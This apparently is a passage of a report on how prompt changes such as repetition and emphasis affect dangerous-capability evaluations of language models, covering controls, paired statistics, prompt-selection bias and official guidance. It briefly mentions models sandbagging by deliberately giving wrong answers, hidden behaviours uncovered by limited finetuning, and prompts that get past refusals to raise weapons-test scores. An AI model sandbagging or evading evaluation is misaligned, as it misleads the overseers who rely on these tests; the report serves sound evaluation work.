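METR is more cautious about lowering a score. It recognizes "spurious successes", but worries that evaluators could make a model look safer by declaring too many successes spurious. It therefore recommends changing and rerunning a task only if there is a clear bug or if new tests with people show that the task is easier than it first appeared. Evaluators should likewise have to show where a gain came from before dismissing it as a prompt artifact.

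### Sources of false gains

Repeating a prompt or capitalizing part of it can change a model's score but not its abilities, so the evaluator has to work out which score measures those abilities better. Lin distinguishes whether a prompt caused a change from what the score measures. In one case Lin describes, researchers had reported that GPT models had human-like moral preferences, but replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of them. The new labels caused the reversals, which makes it doubtful that the test was measuring moral preferences at all.

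The most direct false gain comes from a prompt that leaks the answer, as in the letter-case study by Dillitzer and colleagues, where capitals marked the correct option. Other text in the prompt can also leak answers. In a control experiment, *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) gave a model a problem to solve along with solutions to unrelated problems. Of the model's 192 wrong answers, 104 matched an answer from one of the unrelated solutions. The experimenters had removed any solution whose answer was also correct for the target problem, so copying could only lower the score. In an ordinary prompt with multiple-choice examples, copying a letter from an example would sometimes give the right answer.

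Emphasizing a wrong option can reveal whether emphasis leaks the answer. *Sham emphasis* puts the same capitals or asterisks on irrelevant or randomly chosen words to test whether it matters which words are emphasized.

#### Answer format and automatic scoring

A prompt can raise a score just by leading the model to answer in a form that the scoring program recognizes. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, they scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. They also had another language model judge whether each written reply meant the same as the correct answer.

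On ARC Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates when answers were scored by comparing probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. An evaluator who used only probabilities and started with the worst template might think a better template had uncovered a hidden ability. The model did have the ability, but the scoring method caused the low score, so the remedy is better scoring rather than a special prompt.

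Automatic scoring doesn't always cause this problem. Hua and colleagues scored the MATH benchmark with a program that recognized different ways of writing the same expression, and its model rankings were about as consistent across templates as the judge's.

Scoring doesn't explain every effect of wording. Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma-2's answers were either all right or all wrong across the templates for 86% of the ARC Challenge questions, but for only 52% of the much harder GPQA Diamond questions. So even with human graders, the wording changed whether the answer was right on nearly half of the GPQA questions. Some of those changes may be guesses by a small model on questions beyond its ability. But tests of specialist knowledge are more like GPQA than ARC, so evaluators can't assume that better scoring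 will remove all prompt effects from such tests.

As a control, evaluators can grade every reply by its meaning, without telling the grader which prompt produced it. If the gain from changing the prompt disappears, it came from format or scoring. The grader needs checking too. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen typically have experts grade 50 answers from each new AI system and compare their grades with the automatic grader's. Here, the sample should include replies to both prompts, in case the grader gives higher scores to the style one prompt produces.

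#### Guesses and slips

Jo and Wilson describe another theory from educational testing that helps separate knowledge from luck. A test-taker who has the skills for a question may still get it wrong, which is a slip, and one who lacks them may get it right by a guess or a shortcut. If *m* is the share of questions for which the model has the skills, its expected score is:

score = m × (1 − slip) + (1 − m) × guess

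Suppose a model has the skills for half of the questions, slips on 20% of those, and guesses correctly on 25% of the other half. Its score is 52.5%. If repeating the prompt cuts the slip rate to 10%, the score rises to 57.5%, and the gain comes from skills the model already had. But if repetition only helps the model rule out implausible options, so that 35% of its guesses are right, the score also rises to 57.5%.

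A free-response version of the test can show whether the model made fewer slips or only became better at guessing, because there are no options to rule out and guesses almost never succeed. The score would rise from 40% to 45% in the first case but stay at 40% in the second. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen prefer open-ended questions partly because models can find the right option by eliminating the others. Shuffling the options detects a simpler problem, in which the new prompt makes a model favor a letter that happens to be correct more often than the others.

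Repeated attempts at the same question also help. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the probability of success is above a set minimum, which excludes lucky guesses. METR treats very uneven results, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task, as a warning sign. Some success on very hard tasks may also mean that a model can do well by guessing.

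#### Memorized answers

A prompt change could help a model recall a published answer without helping it to reason. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man named Kevin who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries but has memorized which is which. As a real parallel, they cite a study of causal reasoning that found GPT-4 had memorized much of a dataset of causes and effects. If a prompt change improves results on published questions but not on new ones of similar difficulty, the gain probably came from memory.

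A high score alone does not establish memorization. METR asks for specific evidence, such as long word-for-word quotations from existing solutions, or good results from a model that shows poor understanding of the task.

Memory alone also matters when the information is dangerous. Harding and Sharadin point out that Kevin could still work for an auctioneer who sells only vases Kevin has seen before. Similarly, a model that recites a dangerous laboratory procedure from memory could help someone who needs exactly that procedure. The evaluator should not describe this as scientific reasoning, but should still include it in an assessment of misuse.

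#### Willingness to answer

A prompt can also change how often a model attempts the task. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen therefore calculate accuracy both on all questions and on only those the model attempted. Suppose a model attempts 60% of the questions and gets 70% of those right, for a total score of 42%. If a line of emphasis leads it to attempt 90%, and it still gets 70% of those right, its score rises to 63% only because it answers more questions.

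Harding and Sharadin use the same distinction to compare prompting methods. They suggest that worked examples help partly by getting a model to attempt the intended task, while written reasoning makes the model more likely to succeed when it attempts the task.

A dangerous-capability evaluation should count a score gain that comes from the model being more willing to answer, because someone who gets past a refusal receives the answer. METR classes refusals as spurious failures for a similar reason. But such a gain isn't evidence that the prompt helped the model solve problems.

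Accuracy on attempted questions can mislead if the prompt also changes which questions the model attempts. If the model answers the easy ones first, its accuracy will fall as it attempts more, even if it is no less capable. Comparing only the questions it attempted under both prompts is safer, but can still miss sandbagging, because a model may attempt every question and deliberately give wrong answers.

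### Choosing and interpreting controls

These are the main controls:

| Control | What it checks | Result that would count against a real capability |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on a wrong option | Answer leak | The model switches to the emphasized option |
| Sham emphasis | Whether the choice of words matters | Random words give the same gain |
| Equal-length padding | Whether the content of the repeat matters | Padding gives the same gain, and grading by meaning removes it |
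| Grading by meaning | Format and scoring | The gain disappears |
| Shuffled options | Preference for certain letters | The gain depends on where the correct answers are |
| Free-response version | Guessing and elimination | There is no gain |
| Fresh questions | Memorized answers | There is no gain |
| Same attempted questions | Willingness | There is no gain, although an existing ability may have become easier to reach |
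| Dose-response | Whether the gain follows a pattern | It appears at one number of copies and vanishes at nearby numbers |
| Fine-tuned version | Whether the ability was within easy reach | The fine-tuned model still misses the questions that the new prompt seemed to unlock |

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, requires a prompt to beat a plain baseline and then a placebo of the same form. İşcan gave small programming models 40 tasks that they had trouble solving, along with information about their earlier errors. A placebo prompt kept the same structure but removed the useful content. With four attempts per task, the models passed the initial tests on 10 tasks with the real information and on 12 with the placebo. If İşcan had compared the real information only with a plain retry, the information could have been credited with a gain that came from the form of the prompt.

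If a salience manipulation fails the second part of this rule because padding works as well as a second copy of the question, then re-reading isn't the explanation for the gain. The ability could still be real, as it probably was in Greenblatt's arithmetic experiments, where counting helped Opus 4.5 almost as much as repetition. Padding therefore helps to identify the cause of a gain, but the other controls are needed to establish whether the gain reflects an ability.

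The wording of a control prompt can also affect the result. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) tested whether advice about persuasion strategies helps models judge arguments. Its control was a longer general prompt without the advice, worded in six different ways. Using several versions makes it less likely that one unusually good or bad wording will determine the result.

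A dose-response test varies the strength of a change, for example by using one, two, three and five copies of a prompt. The score doesn't have to keep rising with each copy. Opus 4.5's gains, for example, leveled off after a few. But if two and four copies do nothing while three copies add 10 points, chance is the more likely explanation. Even an orderly pattern is only weak evidence of ability, because more copies could also make a model steadily better at following the answer format.

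Fine-tuning can help test for a latent capability without changing the prompt. The evaluator briefly trains the model on a few separate examples, then gives it the plain prompt. If the model now correctly answers many of the questions it had previously got right only when the prompt was repeated, the ability was probably easy to elicit. Harding and Sharadin accept success after such training as indirect evidence that the original model had the capability, provided that the training takes very little computation.

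*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) makes the check stricter by allowing only a random fraction *p* of the parameters to change, usually over 100 training steps. It then calculates:

R = score after training a fraction p of the parameters / score after training all of them

The method also trains control models of similar size that researchers believe lack the behavior. If R stays higher in the tested model than in the controls when *p* is small, the tested model probably already had the behavior. However, evaluators must find suitable controls and may be wrong about what those models can do.

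Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new capability rather than reveal one it already has. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) calls this distinction essential for evaluation and develops formal definitions for studying it. In the auditing game, brief training improved honest models as well as locked ones, so agreement with a fine-tuned version can support a diagnosis but not prove it.

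### An invented case

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 400 four-option multiple-choice questions on laboratory methods relevant to biological weapons. All the numbers here are invented. When each prompt contains one copy of the question, the automatic scorer counts 208 correct answers, or 52%. When each prompt contains two copies, it counts 244, or 61%.

The evaluator reads the replies and finds that the scorer missed some correct answers because the model wrote out the option instead of its letter. The model also refused 20 questions with one copy but only 8 with two. The evaluator corrects the scoring, then sets aside the refused questions:

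| Comparison | One copy | Two copies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring, all 400 questions | 208 | 244 | 36 |
| Grading by meaning, all 400 questions | 220 | 246 | 26 |
| Grading by meaning, the 380 questions attempted both times | 220 | 238 | 18 |

Scoring therefore explains 10 of the 36 extra correct answers, and willingness explains another 8. The other 18 are the net gain from repetition, which corrected 30 wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong. A paired comparison would have to show that this difference is not due to chance.

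The evaluator then tries the other controls on the remaining gain of about 5 percentage points:

- With padding instead of a second copy, the model gets 222 of the 380 questions right, so extra length explains very little.
- When the evaluator rotates the correct answers through all four letters, the gain is between 4 and 6 points at every letter.
- On free-response versions of 200 questions, the number of correct answers rises from 82 to 91, so better guessing can't explain the whole gain.
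- On 200 newly written questions, it rises from 108 to 118, which makes memorized answers an unlikely explanation.
- Three copies give 240 correct answers and four give 239, so the gain levels off instead of appearing at a single number of copies.

Finally, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on a few separate examples and gives it one copy of each question. The model correctly answers 21 of the 30 questions that it had previously got right only with repetition, and 26 of the 130 that it had missed under both prompts. This agrees with the other evidence, though questions on which the model had given two options similar probabilities would also be easier to recover.

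The most reasonable diagnosis is that only half of the original gain came from repetition helping the model use knowledge it already had. The evaluator should still report 246 correct answers out of 400, or 61.5%, as the level a user could reach, because a person reading the replies would understand an option written out in words and would benefit from the answers the model no longer refused to give. The first score was too low for three reasons: the model used some questions poorly, refused to answer others, and sometimes wrote out an option in words, which the scoring did not count.

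Different control results would have supported the opposite conclusion. Suppose an assistant with access to the answer key had chosen which words to capitalize, and this had produced the same 244 correct answers. Suppose also that the model got 180 right when a wrong option was capitalized, 210 when random words in the question were capitalized, and 211 when the capitalized key words were chosen without the answer key. The model would then be using the capitals to find the answer, and the evaluator would have no reason to raise the original estimate.

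### When only one odd prompt works

Sometimes a gain passes these controls but appears with only one strange prompt, such as three copies of the question separated by rows of asterisks. The model may then lack the capability under the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, which averages over prompts. But the same paper calls a capability latent if prompting can bring it out. Harding and Sharadin require only one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds, and they add that for some harmful capabilities, any situation in which it succeeds may be cause for concern.

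Even if most people would never think of the prompt, misuse is still a risk, because one person can find it and post it online for everyone else to copy. Averaging results over the prompts people use today would miss this risk, since an odd prompt can become common in a few days.

The prompt also has to work on questions that the evaluator didn't use to find it, or its success may be a product of the search. Users must also be able to find it without the answer key. An evaluator can score a hundred prompts on a weapons test and keep the best one, but someone who needs a model's help to make a weapon usually can't tell which answers are right. That person could still compare prompts on ordinary chemistry questions with known answers. An evaluator can test this route by choosing the prompt that scores best on harmless questions and then using it on the dangerous ones. If the prompt also raises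 the score there, users could find it too.

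## Comparing prompts statistically and choosing the best one

In the invented weapons test, repeating each question corrected 30 wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong. On the other 338 questions, the model was right under both prompts or wrong under both, so those questions don't favor either prompt. If repetition made no difference, each of the 42 changes would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, like a coin toss. A statistical test calculates how often 42 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 12.

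A *paired comparison* of this kind looks at two prompts question by question instead of comparing their total scores. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard method is McNemar's test. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which tried 27 combinations of instructions on the same 164 programming problems, gives the formula as:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of answers that changed in each direction. In the weapons test, χ² = 18² / 42 = 7.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.006, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two prompts were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which here means a χ² above 3.84.

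### Greenblatt's gain as a worked example

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, giving Opus 4.5 five copies of each problem raised its score on 907 competition problems from 45.2% to 51.2%. Greenblatt reports a p-value of 5.69 × 10⁻⁷ but not the number of answers that changed, so the counts below are inferred.

The two scores correspond to 410 and 464 correct answers, so b − c = 54. Greenblatt used a paired t-test, which gives nearly the same result as McNemar's test when each answer is simply right or wrong. His p-value means the gain was about five times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Since that standard error is about √(b + c) answers, b + c must be roughly (54 / 5)², or a little under 120. So about 87 answers went from wrong to right and 33 from right to wrong. Putting these rounded counts into McNemar's formula gives 54² / 120 = 24.3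 and a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻⁷, close to the reported one.

Someone who saw only the two percentages might treat them as scores on two separate sets of 907 problems. The standard error of the difference would then be:

√(0.452 × 0.548 / 907 + 0.512 × 0.488 / 907) = 0.023

Treating the two prompts' scores as independent samples makes the gain of 0.060 only about 2.5 times its standard error, which gives a p-value near 0.01 instead of below one in a million. That calculation allows for one prompt getting easier problems by chance, which can't happen when both prompts are tested on the same problems.

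Pairing also lets an evaluator use fewer questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared pairs of models on public benchmarks and found that an unpaired analysis typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. For Greenblatt's two prompts, the ratio is nearly four, because a single model gives the same result with either prompt on most problems.

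### Random answers and related questions

Some answers change even when an evaluator sends the same prompt twice. McNemar's test remains valid because these random changes are equally likely to help or hurt, but the changes make a real effect harder to detect. Evaluators can reduce this problem by collecting several answers to each question with each prompt, averaging them, and comparing the averages question by question. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest gain that a 198-question test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

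Miller advises against setting the model's randomness to zero for this purpose. The model would then always get a true-or-false question right if its success rate had been 60%, and always get it wrong if the rate had been 40%. This removes the randomness within each question but increases the variance between questions, which triples in one of Miller's examples.

Evaluators can also check the whole procedure by comparing two batches of answers to the same plain prompt. Any apparent effect is then a false positive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of test on two samples from the same model.

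Standard formulas also assume the questions are independent. Five questions about the same laboratory procedure provide less evidence than five unrelated ones, because a prompt that helps with one may help with all of them. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence made the standard error three times as large. Paraphrases of one question aren't independent either, so *A Calibrated Instrument* treats each question and its paraphrases as a single unit when it estimates uncertainty.

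### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the gain and on how many answers change. If a share d of answers changes between right and wrong, and the true gain is δ, the required number is approximately:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

This is the formula Kotawala uses, rewritten in terms of changed answers. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the gain at a significance threshold of 0.05. In Greenblatt's example, d was about 13%. The table also shows a less stable model, with d at 25%, and an unpaired test with accuracy near 50%:

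| True gain | Paired, 13% of answers change | Paired, 25% of answers change | Unpaired, questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,540 | 4,900 | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 400 | 780 | 1,560 |
| 10 points | 95 | 190 | 385 |

Kotawala's results for real benchmarks are similar. In 40 comparisons between models, no benchmark had enough questions to resolve a gap of two points or less, but all had enough for gaps above five points.

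Many dangerous-capability tests are too small to detect such gains, particularly when each task takes an agent hours. Suppose a reminder changes the result on five of a test's 40 hacking tasks. Even if all five improve, the p-value is the probability of five coin tosses landing the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. This is above the usual threshold. The smallest result that would pass is six changes, all in the same direction. With so few changes, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is more reliable than using the χ² formula. If eight tasks improve and two get worse, the formula gives a p-value of 0.058, but the exact value is 0.11.

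Ordinary error bars have the same weakness. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual method makes them too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggest the same problem for paired comparisons, where right-or-wrong scores are the hardest case. For these scores, the paper's software uses the Bonett–Price interval, which is designed for paired data.

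A nonsignificant result on a small test is therefore weak evidence that a prompt change does nothing. Suppose repeating the prompt improves seven of 100 answers and worsens six. The measured gain is one point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −6 to +8 points, so the evaluator can't rule out an 8-point gain. The upper end of that interval may matter more than the p-value for a decision about safeguards.

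Repeated attempts can partly make up for a shortage of tasks. If a model solves one hacking task in 1 of 20 attempts with a plain prompt and in 12 of 20 with a reminder, an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.0004. This is strong evidence of an effect on this task, even if the evaluator checked all 40 tasks for such a difference. The result doesn't show that reminders help with hacking in general, but one new success may be enough to change a safety decision if the task is dangerous in itself.

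### The bias from reporting the best prompt

An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the highest score will usually overstate how well the winning prompt works. That prompt may be better than the others, but its score is also likely to have benefited from luck on those questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose an evaluator compares ten useless manipulations with a plain prompt on 100 questions. Each manipulation changes whether the answer is right on 13% of the questions, with improvements and losses equally likely. The apparent gain of the best one follows in three steps:

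1. Each manipulation changes about 13 answers, and each change adds or subtracts one point. The standard deviation of the total is √13, or about 3.6 points.
2. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.
3. The best manipulation therefore appears to gain 1.54 × 3.6 = 5.5 points, although its true effect is zero.

The same calculation gives these false gains for other numbers of prompts and questions:

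| Useless prompts tried | Average false gain, 100 questions | Average false gain, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 5.5 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 6.7 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 9.0 points | 2.9 points |

These figures assume the differences are independent, but all ten manipulations are compared with the same baseline answers, which tends to make their apparent gains rise and fall together. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the average false gain from choosing the best of ten prompts on 100 questions would be 3.9 points.

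The bias is much larger if the evaluator picks the best prompt separately for each question. A model that guesses independently on four-option questions gets 25% right with one prompt. If the evaluator counts a question as solved when any of ten prompts produces the right answer, the same model scores 94%.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, using two automatic methods to find promising prompts for 11 open models. On average, the best prompt's score on the evaluation questions was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference score, depending on the subject and search method.

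Only part of that gap is luck. The reference gives some weight to every shortlisted prompt, and a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to a simple average over the shortlist. A truly better prompt should beat that average. Zhang and colleagues also repeatedly chose the winner using part of the questions and scored it on the rest. Those scores were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than the winner's score on the full set, and this difference is a better estimate of the bias.

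The best prompt can also depend on which questions are sampled. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 prompts on five random samples of 200 MMLU questions. For Mistral-7B, a different prompt came first in every sample. Most of the instability was among prompts with similar average scores, so choosing the wrong one may make little difference to the score. But the instability means an evaluator can't learn much about why a prompt works from a single first-place ranking.

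Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound, which is the average score minus a penalty for unstable scores. With samples of 50 mathematics problems, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on new samples from 22.8% to 31.2%, but with samples of 100 it lowered the score from 29.4% to 27.4%. The method may help to choose a prompt, but the results are too mixed to rely on, and the chosen prompt still needs to be tested on new questions.

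The usual remedy is to split the questions into a development set and a test set before looking at any results. The evaluator tries every prompt on the development set, chooses one, and compares it with the plain prompt on the test set. In the example with ten useless manipulations, the winner would seem to gain 5.5 points on the development set, but its average gain on the test set would be zero. The evaluator makes only one comparison on the test set, so an ordinary McNemar's test is enough. This works only if nobody chooses another prompt after seeing the test results.

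Splitting a small test leaves even fewer questions for the final comparison. Zhang and colleagues' approach, which splits the questions many times and averages the results, makes more efficient use of a small test. However, it estimates how well the procedure for choosing a prompt works rather than the performance of any particular prompt.

### Testing many models and benchmarks

Similarly, when researchers test one manipulation on many models and benchmarks, some results will look significant by chance. Leviathan and colleagues found 47 wins for repetition and no losses in 70 comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce only three or four of each at their significance threshold of 0.1.

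The 70 comparisons are not independent, because all seven models were tested on the same questions and each multiple-choice benchmark appears twice with its parts in a different order. A set of questions that happened to favor repetition could produce several wins at once. This overlap doesn't change the expected number of false results, but it makes large clusters of them more likely. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain 47 wins and no losses across different kinds of tasks.

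The evidence is much weaker when models write out their reasoning. Leviathan and colleagues found five wins and one loss in 28 comparisons, where chance alone would produce one or two of each. If the tests were independent, five or more wins would occur by chance about 1% of the time, but they are dependent, so the true probability is higher. The result fits a small benefit in a few settings better than a general one.

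Corrections for multiple testing make the threshold stricter as the number of comparisons grows:

- The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. It limits the chance of even one false positive.
- Holm's method gives the same protection but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold and relaxes the threshold a little for each one after that.
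- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results that the researcher reports as significant.

Greenblatt's shorter comparison across models contains 72 p-values, of which 37 are below 0.05. With the Bonferroni correction, the threshold falls to 0.0007 and 29 remain significant, including every result for Opus 4.5. Holm's method gives the same 29, and Benjamini–Hochberg gives 32. The gain from repeats for Claude 3 Opus, the earliest model with a measurable benefit, has a p-value of 0.016 and is significant only under Benjamini–Hochberg. DeepSeek-V3's small gain from filler on competition problems is not significant under any of the three corrections.

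The correction has to cover every comparison the researcher ran. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, applies the correction to all of them before producing a table, so users can't correct only for the comparisons they want to publish. Researchers can also choose one main comparison in advance. *FutureBench* (2026) does this in a study of how prompts affect a model's tendency to adopt false answers, and labels its other significance tests exploratory.

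### Estimating scores across many prompts

An evaluator who wants to know how a model performs across a range of prompts does not need to choose one. *TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing models on programming tasks, reports average scores over several prompts. It found noticeable differences between prompts on tasks that included detecting security vulnerabilities. For misuse, the best prompt matters more than the average, so an evaluator needs the whole distribution of scores.

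Testing every prompt on every question quickly becomes expensive. With 100 prompts and 400 questions, the evaluator would need 40,000 answers. A method called PromptEval collects only some of them and estimates the rest. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested uses a Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ measures how well a prompt works and β measures how hard a question is. If a prompt does well on a few hard questions, the model predicts that it will do well on easier ones too. The evaluator could then test each prompt on 20 of the 400 questions, 2,000 answers in total, and estimate the score that 95 of the 100 prompts fall below.

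*N²* (2025) tested a related method on results from 15 models, 57 tasks and 100 prompts. The method fills in a missing distribution of scores using similar models and tasks, and could recover the distributions even with 30% of the entries missing. The US standards agency NIST used another statistical model in its report AI 800-3 to separate sources of variation in the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The same kind of statistical model could include a term for the prompt, to separate its effect from the difficulty of the questions.

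These methods are less reliable for finding rare but effective prompts. The Rasch model assumes that a good prompt helps on all questions, but Meincke and colleagues found that the same change in politeness could greatly help on one question and hurt on another. A few answers may also not be enough to identify a prompt that works on only one type of dangerous task. And if the evaluator picks the prompt with the highest estimated score, that score is again subject to the winner's curse. Zhang and colleagues point out that when PromptEval has every answer, it gives the same inflated score as choosing the best prompt directly.

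### Registering the prompts in advance

None of these corrections works if the evaluator doesn't disclose how many prompts they tried. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a reported gain came from the only manipulation tested or from the best of fifty. Pre-registration addresses this by having researchers write down their plan before collecting data and store it in a repository that records the date.

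*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a procedure for pre-registering AI evaluations. The evaluator registers the goals, methods and planned analysis, then explains any departures from the plan in the final report. The plan can stay private or go only to trusted reviewers, which matters when the prompts or questions contain hazardous information. Carro and colleagues also note that UK AISI uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality.

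For a test of repetition, the plan might specify one copy against two copies, 400 specific questions, one answer per question, and McNemar's test at a threshold of 0.05. It should also state how the evaluator will score refusals and whether they may add questions later. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they become significant produces extra false positives. Some methods allow continuous checking, but in one of Kotawala's analyses they required about 2.15 times as many questions.

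Holding evaluators to a strict list of prompts could cause under-elicitation, because they often learn what a model needs only by trying things. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) accepts that evaluators may need to revise prompts repeatedly to find the upper limit of a capability, and asks them to record what they changed, why, and how the results changed. Evaluators can combine the two approaches by experimenting freely on the development set, recording every prompt, and registering the chosen prompt before using it on the test set.

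## Whether dangerous-capability evaluations should include these changes routinely

Developers have limited time to test a model before release, so adding anything to every dangerous-capability evaluation leaves less time for other work. Whether repeated prompts, filler and reminders are worth that time depends partly on what evaluators already do. Under existing guidance, evaluators should search for better prompts but have considerable discretion in choosing them.

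### What official guidance asks for

UK AISI's protocol has researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study before the main experiment. They report failed techniques as well as successful ones so that colleagues don't repeat the same experiments. The protocol also calls for "exhausting prompt techniques that could improve model performance", including written reasoning. Researchers can't try every possible prompt, but sending a prompt twice is so simple that a thorough search should include it early.

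The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives more detailed advice. It warns that evaluators can underestimate a model if they elicit too little and misjudge it if they fit their methods too closely to the test. To prevent the second error, it suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets:

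- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings
- 20% to 30% for the final result, which nobody looks at during tuning

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and they can leave too few questions for a final comparison of two prompts. With a 400-question test, they would leave only 80 to 120, which is about enough to detect a gain of 10 points but far too few to detect a gain of 5. An evaluator choosing among only two or three prompts can reasonably tune on fewer questions and save more for the final test.

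The guide also recommends grading every model in the same way, but it allows evaluators to use different prompts for different models if they want to know what each one can do. On this view, it is fair to repeat the prompt for a model that benefits from it and use a plain prompt for one that doesn't.

In its protocol for testing autonomous capabilities, METR judges elicitation by whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's score. Under METR's elicitation guidelines, evaluators with several versions of a model or its supporting software should use the one that performs best. The declaration evaluators make at the end covers only known approaches that would predictably improve the score a lot, because METR accepts that another team might find one that works by trying a hundred strategies. This standard favors a short list of techniques supported by published evidence,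 which could include repetition for models that have to answer immediately.

Much of this guidance is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, for example, is a draft set of practices for voluntary adoption that was open for comment until March 2026. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more formal. According to the International Network, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility. Reproducing a score requires the exact prompt, so a developer that repeats its prompts would presumably have to record how many copies it used.

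*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks, written in consultation with 23 experts. At a minimum, the developer should describe how it prompted the model, whether it chose among several answers, and which tools the model had. For full credit, it must also explain how it designed the prompts, with examples if possible. STREAM's grades cover only the reporting, so a developer could get full credit for clearly describing a weak set of prompts.

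### What a developer tests before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how these tests inform a decision. Both names refer to the same model, but the Mythos version has looser safeguards. Because refusals could lower scores on some of the biology tests, Anthropic took several results from an earlier version that had no harmlessness safeguards. In tests where people sought the model's help with biological and chemical threats, they generally used that earlier version with extended thinking (written reasoning), web search and research tools.

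The automated tests for known biological weapons included the following. The last column gives the level that Anthropic considers notable or, for the DNA test, of low concern.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the steps to acquire a virus, first task | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
| Designing the steps to acquire a virus, second task | 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
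| Designing DNA that evades screening | 1 of 10 viruses | 10 of 10 viruses |

A prompt change that shifted the score by three points could have moved the model across the threshold only in the first test. The score on virology questions was far above the experts' average, and the DNA result was far below the level of concern. Even the first test's result was not decisive, because Anthropic had already treated earlier, less capable models as able to help with known weapons, and it applied the corresponding protections to this model too.

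The virology questions also show how much the test software can affect scores. When Anthropic updated the software to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but they are as large as many of the gains from repeating prompts. Evaluators should therefore use the same software version when comparing repeated prompts with plain ones.

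Other decisions rest on evidence that a prompt change would hardly affect. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, the next version, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on one AI research task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, together with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that this model falls short of the threshold for helping to develop novel weapons, but complains that readers can't tell what higher number would have crossed it. Without a stated number, an evaluator can't tell whether a five-point gain from a different prompt should change the decision.

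### The argument for routine use

Repeating short questions adds almost nothing to computing costs. Adding a second copy of each of 500 questions, at 300 tokens per question, adds 150,000 tokens, or $1.50 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. By comparison, METR designed its autonomy protocol for a budget of a few million dollars and about a month of work.

Evaluators also can't tell in advance which models will benefit. Greenblatt's results suggest that models become able to use repeats fairly suddenly, so finding no gain in one generation is weak evidence about the next. A single large study would therefore not settle whether to include these changes routinely, though it would help evaluators decide what to test.

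If the developer doesn't test these prompt changes, users can try them after release. The developer of a closed model can then tighten its safeguards. But decisions to release a model's weights are often irreversible, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, so the developer of an open model has to test the changes before release.

### Objections and replies

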